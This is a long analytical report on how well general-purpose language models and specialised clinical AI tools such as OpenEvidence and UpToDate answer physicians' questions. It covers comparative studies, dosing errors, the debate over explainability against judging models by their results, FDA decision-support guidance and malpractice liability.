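The general models did better in all three parts, and GPT-5.2 scored highest on HealthBench. The table shows the averages for the real queries and how often raters mentioned two kinds of fault in their notes on low-scoring answers.

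| System | Average score (1–4) | Notes of factual errors | Notes of safety-critical omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 3 | 4 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 7 | 8 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 4 | 12 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 2 | 3 |

Despite its licensed journals, OpenEvidence did no better than a free summary of web results. Its lowest score was for clarity (2.84), and Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was "communication, not knowledge". That conclusion looks too generous, because raters reported missing safety information in 12 notes, which is more than a layout problem. The counts are rough, since the notes were optional and the team sorted them into categories only afterwards.

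UpToDate's low score may instead be due to its refusals. It refused 19% of the queries, while the general models refused between 1% and 3%. If raters gave every refusal the lowest mark of 1, its other answers must have averaged about 3.7, since (3.17 − 0.19 × 1) / 0.81 ≈ 3.68. That would put them level with the general models. A hospital might reasonably prefer a tool that answers four in five questions well, provided doctors have another source for the rest.

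Vishwanath and colleagues found no significant difference between the systems in how often raters flagged harmful content (p = 0.55) or hallucinations (p = 0.42). This is weak evidence that the systems are equally safe. Even if a system gave no harmful answers to 100 questions, its true rate of harmful answers could be as high as 3%, because a system with that rate would still give none about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

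The raters also agreed poorly about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was between 0.10 and 0.20. Most of the disagreement was between neighbouring scores, such as 3 and 4. Agreement was higher when the team counted only whether an answer was acceptable (3 or 4). An adjusted measure of agreement (twice the share of matching judgements, minus one) was then between 0.55 and 0.83, which means two raters made the same judgement on roughly 78% to 92% of answers.

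Yet all 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. They could agree on this because each scored about 150 answers, and random variation in individual scores tends to average out over that many. The averages therefore deserve more confidence than the scores of single answers, but they cover only 100 questions from one hospital system.

### Objections to the test

The clinicians' ratings are the best part of the study, but the first version didn't include them. It had only the two public benchmarks, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the sole judge of answers to OpenAI's HealthBench. OpenAI's GPT-5 did very well on that benchmark, and one reviewer called this arrangement circular in the *Peer Review File*. The team then added the real queries and replaced the single judge with a majority vote of three models, the same three it was testing. The reviewer wanted the human ratings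 to be the main evidence, and the team agreed.

Both benchmarks are also public, so models may have trained on the questions. The team collected the clinical tools' answers to them between September and November 2025 but didn't run the general models until February 2026, a long gap in this field. Neither problem affects the 100 real queries, which had never been public and which the team put to every system in February. The MedQA part of the ranking is now out of date, since an OpenEvidence model had a perfect score by September 2026.

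Reviewers also complained that the team typed questions into the clinical tools' web pages by hand but reached the general models through an API, a direct connection for programs. Hidden instructions or length limits on the web pages could have lowered the clinical tools' scores. The team replied that the clinical tools' makers offered no API. It also declined to make the answers equal in length or format, because layout is part of what a clinician gets from a product. That is a fair reason, but leaving the answers as they were weakens the blinding, since a regular user might recognise OpenEvidence's style.

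OpenEvidence, a company valued at $12 billion, sent the journal's editors a letter demanding a retraction and a public apology, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026). AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* takes its title from the company's public attack. OpenEvidence alleged that the benchmarks were contaminated and that the NYU researchers had a hidden conflict of interest. It said they had asked for access to its API to power a competing in-house product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann answered that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its interests as the rules required.

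UpToDate told Spichak that the sample was small, that nobody could reproduce the study and that it lacked a rigorous standard for a correct answer. The team had published its scoring guide and some sample questions, but not the full set of questions. Peter Bonis, the chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer Health, told Palmer that language models acting as judges tend to reward "family resemblance".

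The most serious objection is that the questions may have favored GPT. All 100 queries came from people who had chosen to ask GPT, and they may have chosen it for questions that suit it. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's doctors tended to type short, concise questions. The other objections are weaker. Contamination can't explain the result on private queries, and a conflict of interest could hardly influence 12 raters who didn't know which system they were scoring.

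The study also did not assess the quality of citations, which are the main thing the clinical tools offer. Vishwanath and colleagues acknowledged this after a reviewer raised it.

### A rival study and an independent one

Three days after the paper came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. Less than two weeks later, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) published it as a preprint, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, and this time OpenEvidence won. They took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June and showed 149 practising physicians pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty. The physicians did not know that the answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

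Each system's main score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25, Claude and Gemini about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. Physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answer to GPT-5.5's 45% of the time and GPT-5.5's 15% of the time, so they saw no difference in the remaining 40%.

OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection and supplied the questions. It also emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.2% completed the evaluation, and paid those who took part. About half of the raters had OpenEvidence accounts. Feng and colleagues state that none of them is affiliated with the company, and Feng ran the statistics without knowing which system was which. They also released the questions, answers and ratings, so others can check the analysis, which isn't possible with the NYU queries.

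OpenEvidence also led among physicians without an account (+23 for accuracy), on HealthBench questions (+14), and when its answer was the shorter of the two (+17). This weakens the suspicion that the result depended on account holders, the choice of questions or longer answers. Oddly, its largest lead in the main analysis, 39 points, was for the quality of its sources, even though the physicians saw no citations. They must have judged from guidelines and studies mentioned in the text, or from a general impression. The median comparison took about two minutes, which left little time to look anything up.

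In each of these studies, the questions came from users of one kind of system, and that kind performed best. Oermann told Palmer that the questions in the second study were far longer than those from NYU. Both results could be right for the questions each study used.

A third comparison avoids this problem because its cases came from neither kind of system. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 100 cases that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists for written advice. Panels of three physicians rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much each would help or harm the patient. An error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed that it was.

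The July 2026 version includes OpenEvidence and three other retrieval-based clinical tools, from Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. Palmer reports that the four tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. The researchers detected no significant differences among the four. More than 80% of the severe errors across all systems were omissions, such as leaving out a vital test. When Wu and colleagues changed details that should not have affected the advice, the clinical tools' scores fell less than those of the general models.

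This is the best evidence for specialised tools so far, and their makers did not run the study. But the researchers reached the four tools through APIs that the companies had agreed to open. When they also tested products by hand on the basic cases, every product with both results scored lower by hand than through the API. The tests were done on different dates, which may explain some of the gap. Still, most doctors use the web page or app, so the NYU team's manual typing may have come closer to the results they get.

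The test also does not show that the medical sources produced the advantage. When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to give complete advice, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse. They think the companies had probably built careful instructions into their products. Such instructions, which a hospital could write for a general model, could explain part of the lead. Researchers could isolate the effect of the sources only by running one model with the same instructions under three conditions: without documents, with open web search, and with a selected medical collection. None of the three studies did this.

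### Wrong doses and misplaced research

Averages also hide the kind of mistake that worries a pharmacist. Jessica Bergsbaken and four colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked OpenEvidence specific questions about drug treatment. They found mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose, according to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). When asked about managing a miscarriage, the tool summarised research that did not apply.

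The miscarriage answer looks like a failure of selection, since sound research can still concern a different situation. The Wisconsin team also found that the tool summarised its sources inaccurately. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice on a librarians' blog, points out that earlier research had largely overlooked this fault. Such errors occur at the answer step, so a better library would not prevent them.

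A few chosen questions can show that such errors happen, but not how often. The paper was out by June 2026, so it also predates the models that OpenEvidence introduced in September. General models get doses wrong too, some of them dangerously, according to Doximity research reported in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026). Doximity sells a competing dose-checking tool, which did better than the general models in that research.

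The Wisconsin finding casts some doubt on how Adam Rodman, a physician and AI researcher who took no part in the NYU study, divides his questions between tools. He told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups "like a drug dose" and takes tricky cases to a general model. Retrieval should handle doses well. They are also easy to check against the official prescribing information, and doctors should do that before giving an unfamiliar drug, even if they used the tool to save time.

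### What selected sources add

The clearest benefit of tying models to the medical literature is that doctors can trace answers to their sources. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated, so a doctor who follows one of these links will almost certainly find a real paper. Most of the citations were recent and from high-impact journals.

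Lotan and colleagues did not examine whether the cited papers support the sentences that cite them. Their figures also work out to about 33 references per prompt, too many for a clinician to read between patients. A link to the paragraph that contains the dosing rule would be more useful than a long bibliography.

The second gain is more current answers, but this depends on how well the publisher maintains the collection. UpToDate's articles show the dates of their last revision and last literature review. An older library guide from Quinnipiac University lists OpenEvidence's currency as "unknown" and mentions professors who had seen it miss newer articles and drugs. The professors' reports are anecdotal and may be out of date, but a hospital can easily test the tool by asking about a guideline that changed last month.

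Published research can also be weak or wrong, and a tool that repeats it accurately will repeat its faults. OpenEvidence addressed this in July 2026 with EvidenceGrade, which gives each answer a letter grade based on factors such as study design and the strength of the results. A language model assigns the grade, so the grade needs checking too. The choice of sources can also be biased if a company's licensing deals make some journals easier to search than others.

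A correct summary of a good trial may still not fit the patient. If the trial excluded people over 80, its average result is an uncertain guide for a man of 82, and someone has to judge how far it applies. For some patients no good study exists, and a tool that keeps strictly to its sources should then give no recommendation. Some of UpToDate's refusals may therefore have been right, even though the doctor still had to decide what to do.

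## The case for judging models by their results

The clinicians in the NYU comparison preferred the answers from general-purpose models without knowing which system had written each one. Some philosophers would say they did not need to know. On this view, a model deserves trust if its advice turns out well in proper tests, whether it learned from textbooks or forums, and even if nobody can explain how it works.

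Philosophers developed this position mostly before doctors had chatbots, and they had narrower programs in mind, such as those that look for cancer in scans. A program like that gives one kind of answer to one kind of input, so it is much easier to test than a language model.

### The argument from aspirin

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known case for judging by results in 2019. His argument runs roughly like this:

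1. People expect experts to explain their advice. A structural engineer can do so because engineers understand nearly all the forces acting on a bridge.
2. Doctors often lack that kind of knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still unclear why lithium steadies mood.
3. Where knowledge of causes is patchy, a convincing explanation may be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, on the theory that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials showed that the theory was false.
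4. A good trial can show that a treatment works even if nobody knows why.
5. Doctors' own judgement is partly opaque too. When a patient differs from the people in the trials, a doctor adjusts the treatment from experience and often can't say exactly how.
6. Choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain therefore puts patients at risk, and someone would have to show a benefit that makes up for this. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice".

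*“Just” accuracy?* argues against London's conclusion but accepts his description of medicine as full of uncertainty. The history of failed theories also supports him. In one trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying more often than the others.

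London would restrict each system, however accurate it is, to the tasks on which it has passed tests, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. One of his examples is a program that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than other programs but rated people with asthma as being at lower risk than average. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers who found this preferred a less accurate model that they could inspect and correct. London replies that the program was right about patients who get the usual care, and that nobody should use it to decide who gets that care.

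That is a fair reply, but this program would have scored very well in a test on old records, and people needed some medical knowledge to see the danger. London also wants trials that compare a system with standard care before clinics adopt it. Such a trial might have exposed the problem, though perhaps only after some patients with asthma had gone without intensive care.

### Reliability as a ground for belief

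London's argument is about which systems to use. A related theory, computational reliabilism, concerns when someone is justified in believing what a program produces. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, proposed it for computer simulations, and Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied it to medicine. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing a result if it came from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The formal version compares two probabilities:

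P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable process that has been lucky so far)

Durán and Jongsma imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Suppose it has been right 20 times out of 20. An unsound program could have the same record if all 20 patients happened to be easy cases, so the record alone can't tell a doctor which kind she has. The theory therefore calls for four kinds of evidence:

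- comparison of the program's output with known solutions and experimental data
- checks that the results don't depend on some arbitrary feature of the model
- its history of success and failure in use
- the judgement of experts

None of these requires anyone to trace how the program reached a particular dose. Durán and Jongsma doubt that tracing would help much. If a second program maps the parts of a mole that led the first to diagnose melanoma, the doctor has to trust the second program, which may be just as hard to inspect.

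Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, says that a model's reliability depends on sound scientific practice and scrutiny by a community of experts, as well as on its performance. He gives the example of a program that two computer scientists trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing that a man is a criminal because of his facial features, however high the score.

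Someone who judges models only by their results could answer that this was a bad test. A conviction is a poor measure of whether someone has committed a crime, and a score on one set of photographs is weak evidence of how well the model would judge strangers. That answer works, but it relies on knowledge of crime and courts that no score provides. Tests of medical models also require outside knowledge, in this case of medicine, because someone has to decide what counts as a right answer.

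### What explanations add

A hospital could test a system thoroughly and still want an explanation of each answer. In 2021 the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, with Oakden-Rayner and Beam, argued that current methods can't supply one that is useful for a single patient. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument. Explanation methods can help people study how a model behaves in general, but in an individual case users too often can't tell whether the explanation makes sense, so they fall back on intuition. If a coloured overlay on a scan highlights the kidney, a doctor may assume that the program responded to the kidney when it responded to something else in the highlighted area.

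Explanations can also reassure people who ought to be worried. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a 2020 talk by Ghassemi, describes a study in which people caught fewer of a model's obvious errors when they could see exactly how it weighed the facts than when it gave no explanation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites research in which explanation methods produced reassuring accounts of untrained models. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still describes such methods as unstable and only loosely connected to what the model does.

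Hatherley and colleagues nevertheless defend approximate explanations. In a study they cite, radiologists using a program to find lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the program also highlighted the areas that had influenced its output. They were more likely to follow the program when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Cinà and colleagues add that explanations are easier to judge when they refer to facts that mean something to a doctor, such as a patient's weight and blood sugar, than when they refer to pixels.

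The radiology result is good evidence for those overlays. It is also consistent with London's argument, because he asks for measured gains in accuracy and could treat the overlay as part of the system and test the two together. The result doesn't apply directly to language models, whose written explanations may not reflect how they reached their answers.

### Where a model differs from a drug

Aspirin contains the same substance and acts on the body in the same way from year to year. Many programs, however, change as they take in new information, as Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a doctor who enters the same details for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis may not be better, because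 adding training data sometimes lowers a model's accuracy. Updates can also make a doctor's sense of when to trust the program less reliable. In research that Hatherley cites, the accuracy of people working with a program dropped sharply after an update and recovered only as they got used to the new version.

London's supporters can answer that a new version is like a new drug and needs its own test. Hospitals could then insist on a fixed version, if the supplier will provide one. The range of questions is a harder problem for them, because a drug's label lists the conditions it treats, while a doctor can ask a language model anything. Testers could collect a fair sample of the questions doctors ask and measure how often the model answers correctly. The result would hold for common questions like those in the sample, but would be little evidence of how well the model handles a rare disease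 that came up once or never.

A model's reliability can also vary between patient populations. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer treatment adviser, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. Differences between patient groups can go unnoticed even within one hospital, as some invented figures illustrate.

| Patients | Model wrong | Doctors wrong |
|---|---|---|
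| 900 aged under 80 | 27 (3%) | 54 (6%) |
| 100 aged 80 or over | 20 (20%) | 10 (10%) |
| All 1,000 | 47 (4.7%) | 64 (6.4%) |

The model is better overall but twice as bad for the oldest patients. Using it only for people under 80 may not be enough, because every patient belongs to many groups at once and, as Hatherley says, there may be no good reason to prefer the figures for one group over those for another. A woman of 70 with kidney disease might do well to trust the model based on the figures for her age group, but to distrust it based on those for kidney patients. Testers could look only at women of 70 with kidney disease, but then they might have just four cases.

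A reliable model can also become unreliable over time. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that learns to expect severe cancer in people who live near a toxic factory. After the factory closes, the program keeps recommending surgery that some residents don't need. They argue that only randomised trials would reveal this overtreatment. This is a serious criticism of the four kinds of evidence in computational reliabilism, but it fits London's position well because Véliz and colleagues are demanding better results, not explanations.

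### Predicting failure from mechanism

Aspirin's later history also shows what doctors gain from knowing how a treatment works. Aspirin helps prevent heart attacks by permanently disabling an enzyme in platelets, the blood cells that start clots. Ibuprofen attaches temporarily to the same part of the enzyme and can block aspirin from reaching it. A doctor who knows this can predict that taking ibuprofen first may cancel aspirin's protection, even if no trial has tested the combination.

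London could reply that such predictions are often wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their makers usually had a theory of why the drugs should work. A mechanism is a good reason to run a test, but it can't replace one. Cinà and colleagues use the same failure rate to argue against him. Because trials are slow and expensive, they say, developers should use explanations to discard implausible models before trying them on patients. They see no need to choose between testing and explaining models, and they are right that a hospital could want both without contradicting London's argument.

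The comparison with drugs also blurs two kinds of ignorance. Doctors once used aspirin without knowing how it affected the body, but they may fully understand a treatment that a language model recommends and not know how the model arrived at its advice. A doctor who asks about apixaban, for example, can justify the dose by checking the dosing rule herself, without knowing how the model works. This makes opacity less alarming for questions with a published answer. For other questions, she has only the model's track record to go on, and that record is thinnest for unusual questions.

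### Reasons owed to patients

A patient may want more than a likely good result. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that recommends chemotherapy. Its advice may contain hidden judgements about how much pain a longer life is worth, and if neither doctor nor patient can find them, the patient can't properly consent.

Durán and Jongsma agree that reliability justifies belief but not action. In their example, a program detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a premature baby. Two doctors can both believe the program and still act differently, each for the sake of safety. One gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Durán and Jongsma propose that systems rank suitable treatments, with either the system or the doctor supplying the risks, so that the patient can choose. The doctor then has to explain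 the treatments, which she can do without explaining the algorithm.

That largely meets the objection, and a language model can easily produce such a list. But the list doesn't help a patient who has no choice to make. *“Just” accuracy?* is about allocating scarce medical resources, where fairness may require reasons that the losing patient can examine. If a program's score puts a man second in line for the last intensive care bed, knowing that such scores are usually accurate is little comfort. He may want to know whether his disability lowered his score. London's safeguard is to confine each system to the tasks it has been tested on, so that nobody can use it as cover for prejudice. Even if a test establishes who is most likely to survive, the hospital still has to justify giving that person the bed.

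### Which results would be enough

Theunissen and Browning (2022) argue in *Putting explainable AI in context* that accuracy alone is insufficient, and any serious version of the results view has to accept that a score alone proves little. London asks for prospective trials that compare models with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients, but he sets no numbers. His position still implies a fairly exact standard once someone specifies the use, such as advising a clinic on whether adults with a cough need antibiotics.

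| | Enough | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Doctors working as they do now, with their usual references, and any better tool the clinic could use | Last year's model, or doctors without their references |
| Population | All adults who come in with a cough at clinics like this one, with results for high-risk groups reported separately | Exam questions or tidy written cases |
| Outcome | Hospital admissions, antibiotics taken and side effects over 30 days | Agreement with doctors, or how much people like the answers |
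| Permitted error | A limit fixed in advance, such as no more than 0.5 percentage points more admissions | A good average with no limit on serious harm |

Meeting this standard takes a lot of patients. Suppose that 1% of adults with a cough normally end up in hospital and that the model is exactly as safe as the doctors. With the usual statistical conventions (a 95% confidence interval and an 80% chance of passing), each group would need about this many people:

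n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 6,200

For people over 80, the normal rate might be 5%, and the same half-point limit would require about 30,000 people in each group. A hospital could accept a looser limit for this age group, but that would allow more possible harm to the patients most at risk.

The supplier would probably have replaced the model by the time such a trial ended. Supporters of judging models by their results could rerun each new version on stored cases and repeat the trial only if the advice changed. That would be sensible, but it assumes that a version that matches the old one on the stored cases will also match it on other cases. Supporting that assumption requires some knowledge of how the model works or what changed, which judging by results was supposed to make unnecessary.

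Even if the model passed the trial, a doctor who thinks a patient needs antibiotics would still have to decide what to do when the model advises against them. Computational reliabilism suggests following whichever of the two is more reliable, but Hatherley objects that often nobody knows which that is. The trial would have compared the model with doctors in general, not with this doctor, who has just listened to the patient's chest.

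## The case for leaving the final judgement to the clinician

If a doctor has just listened to a patient's chest and disagrees with a model's advice against antibiotics, most medical organisations would let the doctor decide. On this view, nobody needs to settle whether the model understands medicine. It can even be wrong fairly often, as long as a qualified person can examine the basis of its advice and is free to reject it, as doctors already do with a colleague's opinion.

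The argument assumes that the doctor's review removes more errors than it adds. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the model is wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the doctor corrects, and *o* the share of the model's correct answers that she wrongly overrules. Then:

share of wrong decisions = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

The case for having a doctor review a model's advice gets weaker as models improve, unless doctors also get better at recognising good advice. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and the doctor corrects 80% of its errors but overrules 5% of its good advice. Together they are wrong in 6.5% of cases (2% + 4.5%), which is better than the model alone. If a newer model is wrong in only 2% of cases and the doctor behaves as before, together they are wrong in 5.3% of cases (0.4% + 4.9%), which is worse than the model alone.

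In September 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla wrote in *JAMA* that, for the cognitive parts of medicine, AI alone "is likely to be better than physician-only or physician-AI hybrid care". John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected that some of the studies they relied on were simulations (Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*).

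### Four criteria in US law

US law already relies on the clinician's review. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 takes some decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, so its developers do not have to satisfy the FDA's device rules before selling it. The law firm Covington sets out four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns from instruments such as heart monitors.
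2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, whether about a patient or more general.
3. It supports a healthcare professional, or gives her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables her to review the basis for its recommendations independently, because the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

Under the exemption, a language model can therefore summarise a radiologist's written report but not interpret the scan itself. Software that relies only on single measurements, such as a blood test result, also generally qualifies, according to AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*. The exemption covers only advice to professionals. If the model gives the same advice to a patient, the FDA's ordinary policies for digital health products apply.

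The review criterion is about what the software is for. It requires a developer to make review possible, but nobody has to show that doctors carry it out.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on how it interprets these criteria. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Lawyers at the firm Covington found useful clarifications in it but no fundamental deregulation.

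The largest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 version, a tool had to offer a list of options, even when only one was sensible. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against a tool that recommends one option, if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. For example, software may suggest one particular approved drug based on a patient's symptoms and history. Such software is still technically a device, as Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* points out, and the FDA has only chosen not to enforce the rules against it. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* finds the policy "a bit confusing", because the guidance still excludes software that gives a specific treatment output or directive. The guidance also doesn't explain how a developer should decide that only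 one option is appropriate, which doctors often disagree about.

The FDA also changed its reasoning about urgent decisions. In 2022 it held that software for time-critical decisions did not give "recommendations" as the law uses the term, and critics replied that the law contains nothing about time. The agency has now moved the restriction to the review criterion, arguing that a doctor in a hurry may be unable to examine the basis of the advice. A National Law Review article calls the revision somewhat ironic, because the FDA rejected a formal petition to change several of its old positions as recently as January 2025. Most software for urgent decisions still counts as a device, but the new reasoning is better because haste does make it harder to catch a machine's mistake. The FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical", so a developer can't be sure whether the term covers, for example, a decision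 that a doctor must make within a ten-minute appointment.

The FDA kept its earlier recommendations on what developers should disclose. Developers should tell clinicians who the software is meant for, what information it needs, how it was developed and tested, and whether any of the patient's data are missing or look wrong. In the revised guidance, the FDA puts more emphasis on making this information usable, by presenting the details that matter for the decision first and not overwhelming clinicians with the rest. It also stresses that recommendations must rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed literature.

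That last requirement amounts to an expert standard. Advice based on forum posts would fail it, but a model trained partly on such posts could still pass if it backed each recommendation with something like a guideline, because the FDA is concerned here with the support for the advice, not the training text.

The revised guidance never addresses AI, although the FDA announced the revision as being about AI. Covington notes that the guidance leaves open how a chatbot for clinicians could meet the criteria.

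### Two outputs compared

Two invented examples show how the criteria would probably apply to a language model. In the first, a family doctor asks about the 82-year-old man with atrial fibrillation who weighs 58 kg. The tool lists apixaban at 2.5 mg twice a day, two similar drugs and warfarin. For each option, it quotes the supporting passage from a guideline or the prescribing information. It also warns that the man's recorded weight is a year old.

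In the second, a tool in an emergency department analyses the heart tracing and notes of a woman with chest pain. It displays: "Heart attack 91% likely. Send to catheter laboratory now."

| Criterion | Stroke prevention options | Chest pain alert |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Met: uses age, weight and a blood test result | Not met: analyses a heart tracing |
| Medical information | Met: his record and published guidance | Met for her written notes |
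| Recommendations to a professional | Met: a list of options | Doubtful: one directive |
| Basis open to review | Met: quoted sources, a warning about old data, time to read | Not met: no reasons and only minutes to act |

The first output is likely to be exempt. It resembles the option lists and guideline matching that CITI Program gives as typical examples of support that leaves the decision to the clinician. The software that produces the second output is almost certainly a medical device. It would still be one without the heart tracing, because the doctor would still have neither reasons to examine nor time to examine them. The FDA's leniency towards single recommendations would not exempt it either, since that leniency applies only to software that meets the other criteria.

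A general-purpose model could produce either output, depending on what the doctor types. The criteria suit software with a fixed function that its developer can describe in advance.

The word "basis" is also ambiguous when a language model gives the advice. It could mean the evidence that supports a recommendation, which a doctor can often check, or the process that produced it, which she can't. Many answers with good citations would pass if the law requires only that she can review the evidence, but probably none would if she must be able to review the process. The first reading is more sensible, but it leaves her almost nothing to review when there is little evidence to cite.

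### Later steps by the FDA

In a discussion paper on generative AI of 18 August 2026, the FDA proposed grading a product's risk on two scales, one for the clinical significance of what it does and one for how independently it acts (Katten, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*). The independence scale runs from information that doesn't direct the doctor to do anything to fully autonomous action (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). The list of stroke drugs would be near the bottom of this scale and the chest pain alert further up.

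The paper also suggests assessing products somewhat as medicine assesses trainee physicians, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Companies that make the underlying language models could file technical information with the FDA for device makers to use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that this filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that device makers would still have to prove their own products safe and effective.

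None of this is policy yet. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA asked 26 questions, received hundreds of comments, and was still planning its rules in early November.

The FDA is meanwhile testing a looser approach in a pilot called TEMPO. The pilot exempts selected digital health devices from certain requirements before sale while their makers collect data from patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people. Admission does not mean the FDA has found that a device works. Reuter (2026), in *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*, reported in July that the first participant was Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors.

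By September 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,600 AI-based devices, most commonly in radiology, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Yet after the August paper came out, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA has therefore not judged whether the language models that doctors consult every day give sound advice.

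### The health secretary and the physician groups

On 29 September 2026 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told a summit in Washington that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He said that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told him it would now be malpractice to diagnose or prescribe without at least checking AI. Felipe Millon, an OpenAI executive, made a similar claim at the summit, which OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies helped sponsor.

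The AMA and five specialty societies answered the next day in *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (ACP, 2026). The societies represent family physicians, paediatricians, obstetricians and gynaecologists, internists, and surgeons. Without naming anyone, the six organisations wrote that claims of this kind "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust". They welcomed AI as a source of new tools and insights, but argued that physicians should stay in charge because they assess patients in context, ask questions, exercise judgement and take responsibility for the care they give.

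The groups also have a professional interest in that conclusion, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the opposite one. Neither side's statement included a test of whether patients do better when doctors make the final decision.

Kennedy's reason was that a patient's record may be a thousand pages long, and a doctor with six minutes for the visit can't read it, while AI can. This is a real advantage, but a doctor who has no time to read the record also has no time to find out whether the model's summary left something out. She can check a few of the most important facts, such as allergies and current drugs, but only if the summary links each one to the page it came from.

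### Who answers for bad advice

American courts generally judge a doctor by the standard of care, meaning what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances. In a February 2026 interview that Littrell quotes, Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, said that a doctor has violated this standard if they follow a model's recommendation that falls outside it and the patient is harmed. If the patient does well, there is no damage and no lawsuit, so the doctor gains no legal credit for following good advice.

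Ignoring a model is usually legally safer for a doctor. Suppose it recommends an unusual drug that would have worked, and the doctor gives the standard one, which fails. She did what competent colleagues would have done, so a claim against her would be weak. Her position is worse if the model recommended the standard treatment and she chose something else without a good reason. That choice would depart from accepted practice even if she had no model, and the patient's lawyer could also show that she had a warning on her screen.

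A cautious doctor therefore has a reason to follow a model only when it agrees with ordinary practice. Anderson expects this to slow adoption. Doctors who use a model this way also lose much of what a better one could offer, because it can improve their decisions only by catching slips.

The claim that it is malpractice not to consult AI isn't true under this standard as it works now. Many physicians use AI to summarise research, but checking every diagnosis with it is not customary. However, Anderson predicts that AI will eventually become the standard of care, in some settings before others. A doctor who didn't use it in those settings might then have to explain why.

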